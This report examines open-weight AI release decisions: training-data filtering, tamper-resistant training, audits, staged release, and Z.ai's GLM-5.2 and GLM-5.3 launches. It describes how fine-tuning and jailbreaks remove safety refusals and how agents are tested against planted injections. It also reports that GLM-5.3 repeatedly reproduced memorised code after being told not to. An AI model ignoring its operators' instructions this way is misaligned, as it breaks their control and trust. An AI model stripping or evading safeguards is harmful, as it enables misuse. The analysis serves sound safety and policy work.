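### How much weight the filtering result can bear

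The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and were not trained as chat assistants or agents. The team trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half the questions on the original test correctly. Open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters may learn more from the few relevant documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models need stricter filtering. They also ask whether a model could piece together a dangerous ability from individually harmless documents.

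O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of further training is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could run several thousand for little more money. They think the obstacle is finding suitable training data. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, even though their material is fairly harmless. Text with real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to assemble, but the team did not measure how much of it an attacker would need.

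Results also depend on how a developer does the filtering. Casper and colleagues cite one attempt on gpt-oss that was ineffective. They can't say exactly why it differed from the successful attempts, partly because developers often leave out of their model cards how much data they removed and how much computing they used to remove it.

Most of the evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. O'Brien and Casper led the *Deep Ignorance* experiment and are also the first two names on the review of open problems. The UK AI Security Institute calls data filtering one of the two most important techniques available, but it relies on the same experiment, which it helped to run. A separate team got similar results with models of up to 500 million parameters, and the institute reports that Anthropic also reduced harmful abilities by filtering while keeping useful ones. A developer planning a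 large model in 2026 has good reason to try filtering but can't assume that it will work as well as it did at 6.9 billion parameters.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that fits the results so far. They suggest that being rude or agreeing to help with a crime takes no precise knowledge, so a model can do either without having read much of the relevant text. A model may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Growing a particular virus, however, takes exact facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a model has little to learn them from if the developer removes those documents.

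A developer could delete every article about computer attacks from a model's training data, but a model that had learned to program well could probably still work out much of how to carry them out. To write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, a model has to read code, find the flaw and write more code. A programmer who repairs the flaw needs most of the same skills. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive security as their example of abilities that may be too closely intertwined for filtering to separate.

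ExploitBench, a common test of this ability designed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a faulty version of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that repairs the fault. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Much of the specific information it needs is supplied at run time, which is the situation in which filtering failed in the biology experiment.

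The UK AI Security Institute names cyber-offence and biological threats as subjects developers could filter out of training data, but the experiment it took part in covered only biology. Most developers want a model that is good at coding, and they have no proven way to keep such a model from also being good at hacking.

Filtering has a drawback in biology as well. The *Deep Ignorance* filters removed many harmless documents, and a vaccine researcher might want a model trained on the very material the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could get around this by training the model on filtered data, keeping the sensitive material in a separate database and giving only trusted users access to it. A developer that publishes weights cannot control who uses them, so researchers and would-be attackers get the same model.

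### Safety training and attempts to make it last

Developers add refusals to a model late in training, by showing it harmful requests along with the replies they want it to give. Anyone with the weights can remove such built-in safeguards quickly and cheaply.

Tamper-resistant training is an attempt to change that. Circuit breaking is one method, and another, latent adversarial training, can strengthen it. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour. This is meant to address abilities that are present but hidden. Some researchers have used a related method called TAR, but O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiment because it needed a lot of computing and was easily disrupted. In earlier tests by other teams, it had also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated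 tasks.

Most of these methods have failed within several hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance* found that circuit breaking alone stopped working soon after fine-tuning on harmless text began. So if a developer relies on circuit breaking alone, customers who fine-tune the model could remove the safeguard without meaning to.

Training late in the process is probably easy to undo because it doesn't change a model very deeply. An earlier study by Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. A little more training removes it. On this account, a model trained on filtered data differs from one trained to refuse because it lacks the underlying abilities that more training could recover.

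Casper and colleagues write that someone with enough data and enough fine-tuning could undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at most make the work sufficiently onerous. A developer can therefore make misuse more expensive, and it should say how much removing the safeguards would cost. A safeguard that costs €50 to remove will stop people acting on impulse, while one that takes €200,000 and a team of biologists would stop nearly everybody except states and well-funded groups. These amounts are only illustrations, and for most released models nobody has published an estimate.

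### Testing, documentation and companion filters

Testing makes a model safer only if someone acts on the results. The developer of an open-weight model also has to test more than the version it intends to publish. If that version refuses to help with a weapon, the developer still doesn't know what the model could do for someone who removed the refusals.

The UK AI Security Institute recommends full-access audits, in which auditors can change the weights and estimate the most harm that someone modifying the model could cause. It rates these audits and data filtering as the most important techniques available. OpenAI ran worst-case tests of this kind on gpt-oss before releasing it. Like any search for weaknesses, such tests show only how much harm the testers managed to bring out, and someone with more time or a better idea might bring out more. The results also become less reliable over time,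 because attackers can use methods and tools that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

Documentation can outlast every other control because a published report remains accurate about the original weights for as long as anyone uses them. Its value depends on what the developer chose to include. If a model card omits the amount of filtered data, nobody downstream can reconstruct it. The institute has written a checklist of questions that developers could answer about how they managed the risks of a release.

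A releasing developer can supply a good companion filter, such as Llama Guard, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. The institute still sees some use in these filters because they prevent accidents, hinder people with little technical skill, and save downstream developers from having to build their own. Such filters may be very useful to a careful bank.

### The release decision

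The decision whether to publish the weights is the only control that works on everybody, including people who would remove any safeguard. Before publishing, the developer can keep the model private, sell access to a hosted copy, or widen access in steps, known as staged release. The UK AI Security Institute says that withholding the weights of a high-risk system can be a strong defence against many of the risks of release.

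One developer's restraint protects the public only until another developer publishes a model that can do the same things. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare, and a developer near the front of the open-weight field has some control over how long it lasts.

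### How Z.ai used its controls

The Chinese developer Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, released two powerful open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and handled them rather differently.

The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June. SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested it and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

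US government tests suggest that Z.ai did some safety training, though the results were mixed. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which require an agent to build a working exploit over many steps and do not mention any bad intention.

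The two evaluations are easy to reconcile if SaferAI's tasks also left out any sign of malice. Z.ai seems to have trained the model to react to what people say they intend, which an attacker can leave out.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI also tested whether hostile instructions planted in emails, calendar entries and documents could take over an agent running on the model. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist newly devised ones for longer than the other open-weight models. Resistance to these attacks is a different kind of safety, which protects the businesses that build on the model. Z.ai did not report any results of its own on safeguards or on this kind of attack.

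Other open-weight developers have not necessarily done more. The UK AI Security Institute said that safeguards had barely hindered its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but this delayed the testers only briefly.

Z.ai took more care over GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Z.ai clearly could have taken the same steps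 in June, when it published a somewhat weaker model without them.

According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection for GLM-5.3: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is built into the weights.

Two weeks is also too short for some of the controls in the inventory. In that time, a developer can adjust refusals and its partners can start repairing the flaws the model finds. But the developer can't filter the pretraining data, because that may mean retraining the model from scratch. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A registration rule can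 last as long as a model stays hosted, whereas Z.ai's guardrails ended when it published the weights under a licence that places almost no limits on use.

About a month later, researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reported that GLM-5.3 had come out without meaningful safeguards against misuse (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

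### What no developer can do and what a developer leaves undone

No developer can monitor a model on other people's computers, so Z.ai shouldn't be criticised for failing to do so with GLM-5.2. But it is reasonable to ask why Z.ai published no safeguard results for the model. A developer can test a model and report the results without controlling the copies, as OpenAI had done for gpt-oss the year before.

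Refusals are a harder case. GLM-5.2 did worse than the American models in CAISI's tests, but CAISI ran those hosted models with their providers' external safeguards switched on, including classifiers where the provider used them, while it ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights. Part of the difference therefore comes from publishing weights at all, and would have appeared however hard Z.ai had worked on its safety training. A comparison with other open-weight models is better evidence of Z.ai's own choices, and GLM-5.2 did better in that comparison than most people would guess from SaferAI's result.

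Z.ai might also say that it was right to allow exploit-building. Defenders build exploits to check whether a flaw is real, and Hugging Face turned to open-weight models in the summer of 2026 because closed ones had blocked its investigation. If that was Z.ai's reasoning, it made a choice about who should benefit and could have explained it. Trying to train the model to refuse such tasks and failing would be different from choosing to allow them. An outside test can't show which happened, which is another reason to want the developer's own account.

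Filtering biology data out of the training set is only partly within a developer's control. Nobody has shown publicly that it works in a model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, so a developer can't promise that it will. But any developer that trains its own model can try it, measure the effect and publish the result, good or bad.

A developer may have no safeguard against the use of its model for hacking that would survive release, but it can still decide when to publish the model and whether to publish it at all. Nobody can now withdraw GLM-5.3, and Z.ai knew this would be the case when it settled on two weeks.

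## Why irreversibility changes the release decision

Z.ai chose to keep the weights of GLM-5.3 private for two weeks, though it could have withheld them for six months or for good. When it announced the model, it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the published weights, Axios reported. Whether two weeks was sensible depends on what Z.ai stood to gain by waiting longer.

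A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them once they are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk. A developer that wrongly holds a model back can correct the mistake by releasing it later, losing some months of benefits, but it can't reverse a mistaken release.

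### What a developer can and cannot take back

Copies of open weights spread quickly. On 6 September, about nine days after Z.ai published the weights, the model card *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads. One company may account for many of these, so the number of separate users was probably much lower. But even if Z.ai withdrew the model, anyone who still had a copy could upload it again.

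People also build on the copies. The same page listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. ASCII.jp's *「誰でも入手できるAI」がサイバー攻撃を自律構築 Anthropicが「GLM-5.3」に警鐘* reported Anthropic's finding that third parties had published versions with weakened safeguards within days of the release. All of these versions would remain if Z.ai deleted the original.

What people learn from a model is as hard to withdraw as its published weights. Someone who has used GLM-5.3 to write an exploit keeps the exploit even if the model disappears. Others can also train published weights further, so the weights may turn out to be capable of more than the developer measured. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. By Z.ai's figures, that training raised the score on ExploitBench, which tests exploit-building, from 24.4 to 54.4. Another group with enough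 computing power and skill could attempt something similar with the GLM-5.2 weights, which have been public since June.

Other parts of a release are easy to reverse. Z.ai can stop hosting GLM-5.3, stop supporting it and keep its next model private. The danger can also shrink even though the weights stay the same, because an exploit stops working on computers whose owners have installed the patch.

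Permanence is an advantage for some users, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that they run on their own machines. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes how Z.ai promoted the earlier model to companies that feared losing access to American models for political or commercial reasons.

### When waiting is worth it

This example uses invented numbers to show how irreversibility affects the decision. Suppose releasing a model today would bring a benefit of 10, but there is a 5% chance the model has a hidden hazard that would cause harm of 100. The expected harm is 5, so releasing now has an expected value of 10 − 5 = 5.

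The developer could instead wait for a test that would reveal the hazard. The delay cuts the benefit to 8, because users go without the model for a while. There is a 95% chance that the model is safe and the developer releases it. Otherwise, the developer doesn't release it, so there is neither benefit nor harm. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, which is better than releasing now.

If the developer could recall the model as soon as the hazard appeared, cutting the harm from 100 to 10, releasing now would be worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The developer would then do better to release at once and deal with any problems later, as OpenAI did when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o.

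The test matters as much as the inability to recall the model. If a developer waits, learns nothing and publishes anyway, the benefit falls to 8 while the risk stays at 5, so the release is worth only 3.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, no recall possible | 10 − 5% × 100 | 5 |
| Wait for a test that reveals the hazard | 95% × 8 | 7.6 |
| Release now, with a recall that limits the harm to 10 | 10 − 5% × 10 | 9.5 |
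| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 8 − 5% × 100 | 3 |

Irreversibility is a reason to delay only if the delay brings information or better defences. An imperfect test can provide enough information. If it catches a share *d* of hazards and raises no false alarms, waiting is worth 3 + 4.6 × *d*, which is more than releasing now is worth once *d* passes about 43%. Better defences can justify a delay even without a test. If the wait gives defenders time to reduce the possible harm from 100 to below 60, releasing the model afterwards is worth more than releasing it now, even though any hazard is still in the model.

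The 5% chance that a new model has a serious hazard is the least certain number here. Nobody knows the real chance, and a developer that wants to publish has a motive to guess low. If the true chance were above 10%, releasing now would be worse than never releasing the model.

### Widening access in steps

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step, evaluates the model at each step, and publishes the weights last, if at all. This gives it time to look for hazards and help defenders prepare before the release becomes irreversible. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines on 31 July 2026, explains the purpose of each step.

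| Who gets access | What they can do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders | Send requests to a hosted model | Finding and repairing weaknesses before attackers have a similar model |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune a hosted model | Building tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Study the weights and the model's internal activity | Learning how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model is without them |
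| The public | Use a hosted model that the developer monitors | Seeing what kinds of misuse people attempt |
| Anyone | Download the weights | The full benefits of openness |

The first step copies a custom in computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before announcing it. The developer can still revoke access until the last step, although a researcher with a copy of the weights could leak it.

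Hosted fine-tuning, which OpenAI offered for GPT-3.5 Turbo, lets customers adapt a model without receiving its weights. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to recommend this approach because it sells such a service, called Tinker. The company also acknowledges that people can do more harm with a model they can fine-tune than with one they can only prompt.

Thinking Machines says that at each step a developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports. The steps don't have to end in publication, but a model that is too risky to publish today may become acceptable once defences improve. The steps also have to be fairly quick, because what defenders learn from one model is less useful after a stronger one appears.

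The company leaves the hardest questions for a later document: what evidence should justify the next step, how to allow for uncertainty, what should halt progress, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without such criteria, a developer could call almost any schedule evidence-based.

Thinking Machines' first release was a fairly easy case. The company published the weights of Inkling when it launched the model in mid-July, but held back those of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling*. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and found them no more capable in weapons and hacking tests than open-weight models people could already download. Offering only hosted access for more months would have limited what users could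 do and probably taught the company little. It expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

### What two weeks of waiting brought Z.ai

Z.ai had more reason to wait. According to its model card, the model's hacking ability developed "faster than we expected" during training. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on practice hacking tasks, so it must have expected some improvement, but less than it got.

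Z.ai planned to expand its first group of partners over time and give only verified users the most sensitive hacking functions, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai can enforce that restriction only on a service it runs.

Z.ai's model card has a long table of benchmark scores but no results from the safety evaluation, so it is hard to tell what Z.ai learned before it published the weights. Most of the useful public information came afterwards, from other organisations. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic noted this finding twelve days later in their own analysis. In Anthropic's tests, the model built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts.

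The security testing company Irregular reported its results at the end of October, about nine weeks after GLM-5.3's release. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks, each with many dependent stages. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. A business would want to know that before letting the model act on its own.

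If Z.ai had delayed the release by nine weeks without giving outside testers access, it might have learned nothing from the extra time, because Irregular tested the published files. Z.ai could have invited such testers in before release, as Thinking Machines did with four outside organisations. Some of Z.ai's partners may have run similar tests, but the model card doesn't report any.

Two weeks is also a short time to improve defences. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme, trusted defenders had about five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 arrived and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai said in August that its own models had found over 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them serious. Both companies were promoting their own approach, and somebody still has to repair each flaw a model finds. In Z.ai's favour, its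 two weeks came on top of the months defenders had already spent with Mythos Preview, so it may have needed to give them less time than the first developer with a model this capable.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published guidance on when to release a powerful open-weight model. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai. Tse and colleagues limit the guidance to misuse and accidents involving models near the frontier. They leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

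They ask developers to consider four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model and what oversight exists there.
- Threat source: who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users with a published jailbreak to groups with as many resources as a developer.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do for someone who has removed its safeguards.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

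The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model is too dangerous to publish when its release would create more risk than society can absorb. There is no formula for this, so developers have to make an overall judgement. Under this approach, a model could be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next. For instance, if every company that sells synthetic DNA began screening its orders, a model with some knowledge of dangerous viruses would pose less risk.

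Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. A host can refuse some users, but open weights are available to everyone at once, including people who rely on others to remove the safeguards. Hypothetically, a developer might tolerate a hosted model that can complete six of the ten stages of a cyberattack, because it can watch for attackers and ban them, but might set the limit at four stages for an open-weight model.

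The framework doesn't specify how much lower the limit should be, which leaves developers a good deal of latitude. The size of the reduction also depends on what they measure. Tse and colleagues want developers to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and test the result. A score from that test already includes the effect of removing the model's refusals, so the limit wouldn't need to drop as far as it would for a score from the unmodified model.

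After testing, the developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish the weights of a green model if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after someone modified the model. A yellow model needs restricted or staged release, such as hosted access, access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users. The developer suspends or postpones the release of a red model.

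Open weights make the biggest difference in the yellow zone. The developer of a hosted model can manage a yellow risk with user checks, filters and monitoring, but a developer that wants to publish the weights has to reduce the risk first.

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but their source is Z.ai's own announcement, and they don't say which zone the model was in. If it was yellow in mid-August, something should have lowered the risk by the end of the month. Z.ai's extra training to refuse malicious tasks could hardly have done so, because fine-tuning can undo it. The evaluation may have shown less danger than Z.ai had feared, in which case publishing the results would have been the best way to justify the release.

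A developer may also discover after publication that a model belongs in the red zone. Most of the remaining measures are then up to other people. Distribution sites can restrict access to the model and watch for modified versions, researchers can trace which models descend from it, and companies can warn each other about new kinds of misuse. Defenders can speed up repairs. The developer can share what it knows and keep its next model private. In the worked example, these measures would reduce the harm from 100, but they are unlikely to get it down to 10 as a true recall might. They would work better if people had prepared them before the release.

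Developers can also go wrong by judging each release on its own. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk add up over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable. For example, if ten independent releases each had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10%. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the total risk and adjust their thresholds.

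### How much proof to demand

Sixteen months earlier, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) had also proposed matching a model's openness to its risk in *Beyond the Binary*. They put more of the burden of proof on the developer, who in their view should open a model only when there is credible evidence that people can effectively mitigate the risks. Tse and colleagues instead start from the benefits of openness and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

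The two approaches would often give the same answer for a well-tested model, but they differ when evidence is scarce. In the worked example, a developer with no way to test for the hazard would have to keep the model private under the stricter rule, even though releasing it is worth 5 on average. But the 5 depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger, and the value falls to zero if the true danger is twice as high. Requiring proof protects the public if the developer is too optimistic. This protection is most valuable for the strongest models and would be excessive for small ones. Özcan and colleagues point out that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others, and warn against treating them all alike.

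They also want outsiders, including government AI safety institutes and independent experts, to define the thresholds. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai recommends outside audits but leaves the choice of zone largely to the developer. Özcan and colleagues worry that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Even a company with its own rules may not show that it has followed them. Meta, for instance, released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 with no public assessment against its own safety framework.

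### What waiting costs and who bears the cost

Delaying a release deprives users of some of the model's benefit, and sometimes a lot of it. In the worked example, waiting for a perfect test stops being worthwhile if the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to below about 5.3. When a model is good at hacking, the people harmed by a delay include defenders. Only weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.2, Hugging Face used it to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. If Z.ai had held the model back for six months, Hugging Face would have had to find another one.

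Restricted access can also favour organisations that are already powerful. Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software also need advanced defensive tools, and that a few providers of closed models shouldn't control access to those tools. A large bank can probably pass a company's vetting more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. But a developer can help such people without publishing the weights. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, which it could have done with a hosted model.

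Supporters of open weights add that keeping a model closed does not make it safe. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, which 235 companies had signed, argued that closed models can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. This is a good reason to let outsiders test closed models, but a weaker reason to publish the weights, because a provider that finds a fault in a hosted model can still withdraw it. However, if someone steals the weights, the provider can't recall the copies, just as a developer can't recall weights it has published.

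A harder objection to waiting is that a rival may release first. Suppose there is a chance *r* that a rival publishes a model with the same hazard while the developer in the example waits. If one does, waiting prevents no harm. Waiting is therefore worth 7.6 − 5 × *r*, which is better than releasing now if *r* is below 52%. The longer the wait, the higher *r* is likely to be. Open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in the hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so a developer that plans to wait a year can expect others to overtake it.

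Z.ai faced less of this pressure in August than most developers would. It reported that GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours on ExploitGym, a timed test of building attacks, compared with 70 for Kimi K3, a leading open-weight rival. No other open-weight developer seemed about to publish a model as good at hacking, so Z.ai could probably have waited several more weeks without a rival's release making the delay pointless.

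## How added risk is weighed against public benefit

If people can already download a model with the same dangerous abilities, holding back another one protects few people. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain how to estimate this for open-weight models. They count only intentional misuse, and compare it with what closed models and older technology such as web search already make possible.

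A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus may add very little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia, even though the model looks alarming on its own. It may add a lot if it also corrects a beginner's laboratory mistakes, which Wikipedia can't do.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer security teams use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

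1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They tried the steps on two kinds of misuse, as things stood in February 2024.

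| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools |
| Existing defences | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take images down, with limited success |
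| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Many real cases, and non-experts can now target a particular person |
| New defences | Defenders can use the same models | Action against models tailored to this use and against sharing the images |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to tools than attackers | Abusers can move to anonymous or encrypted services |

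The paper concluded that open models added little risk involving software flaws but considerable risk involving sexual images. The conclusion about software flaws assumes that defenders have sufficient access to models. In July 2026, at least one defender didn't, when Hugging Face couldn't get the leading closed models to help it defend against an attack.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left parts of the analysis incomplete. They say those studies could not by themselves show that open models made society less safe, but they don't say the studies were wrong. Some of the disagreement arose because researchers were working on different steps of the analysis. For example, one would show that a model could write a convincing scam email, and another would reply that spam filters catch such emails.

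### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

OpenAI made one of the most thorough published estimates of marginal risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers had usually reported only how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests. The OpenAI team instead tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could.

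OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy of the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They gave other copies further training in biology or hacking, along with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI has kept all these versions private.

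The team then compared the altered models with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from the public version by using jailbreaks or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", a danger level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

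| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the best, though often by little |
| Four biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Hacking contest problems | Worse | Not compared |
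| Five simulated networks to break into | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

Extra training made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. It barely helped with hacking, where the original model had never refused. An attacker could also keep trying. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level contest problem to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system that many would risk exposing the attacker.

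The model failed at hacking mostly because it was bad at long tasks in general. It mismanaged its time, misused its tools or gave up too early on a promising approach. Developers have since made models much better at long tasks, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about an open-weight model released in 2026.

Wallace and colleagues trained only gpt-oss to be dangerous and tested the other open-weight models as published. Worst-case versions of those models would have scored higher, so the comparison probably overstates how much risk gpt-oss added. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor a browser, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched it on most of the biology tests. But the team may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, since their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple.

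According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also wanted to know whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training. On the second question, the researchers thought the release might add a small amount of biological ability. They say the results contributed to the decision to publish.

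Measured against the six steps, the study covers the evidence of added risk well and states its uncertainty clearly. It has little on existing defences or how easily anyone could strengthen them. It also doesn't estimate what the public would gain from gpt-oss, which matters because a small added risk is worth taking only if there is some added benefit.

### Counting both sides

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it leaves out the downsides of keeping a model private.

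Counting only the harm that a release adds can change the decision. In the invented example, a release has a benefit of 10 and a 5% chance of causing harm of 100. Releasing at once is worth 5, and waiting for a test that would reveal the hazard is worth 7.6. But if 80% of the harm would happen anyway, because attackers can get most of what they need from other models, the release adds harm of only 20. Releasing at once is then worth 10 − 5% × 20 = 9, which is more than the 7.6 from waiting.

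But the other models that help attackers probably help honest users too. If 80% of the benefit would also exist without the release, the release adds a benefit of only 2. Releasing now is then worth 2 − 1 = 1. Waiting cuts the added benefit to 1.6, and the model has a 95% chance of passing the test, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 1.6 = 1.52 and is again the better choice.

| What would happen without the release | Release now | Wait for the test |
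|---|---|---|
| None of the harm or benefit | 5 | 7.6 |
| 80% of the harm, none of the benefit | 9 | 7.6 |
| 80% of the harm, 80% of the benefit | 1 | 1.52 |

If 80% of the harm would happen even without the release, releasing now is better only if less than about 58% of the benefit would happen without it. A developer who argues that the dangerous abilities are already available should therefore also say whether the useful ones are.

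The benefit and risk that a new open-weight model adds needn't be equal. A hospital may refuse to use a Chinese model or one with an unclear licence, while a criminal will use whatever works, so a new American or European model could help the hospital a good deal and give the criminal almost nothing new. But if there are already several good open-weight models for translation and coding, a new one that differs mainly in being better at hacking adds more risk than benefit.

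### What the public gains

Researchers who study how models work internally need the weights, as do some who test safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute uses open-weight models in some of its safety research. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which outside researchers can't repeat experiments on them. They also say that some studies need models without safety filters, such as simulations of how people behave online, including their toxic speech.

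The research benefit of releasing another large open-weight model may be modest, because an older or smaller one will do for many studies. Some research can be done without the weights. Qi and colleagues, for example, ran part of their fine-tuning experiment on a hosted model. Other research requires the training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't publish. A researcher needs that data to find out whether a model exaggerates the biases in it.

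Privacy is a more certain benefit, but any open-weight model that people run on their own machines offers it. A new release adds to this benefit only if it can do private work that existing models can't do well enough.

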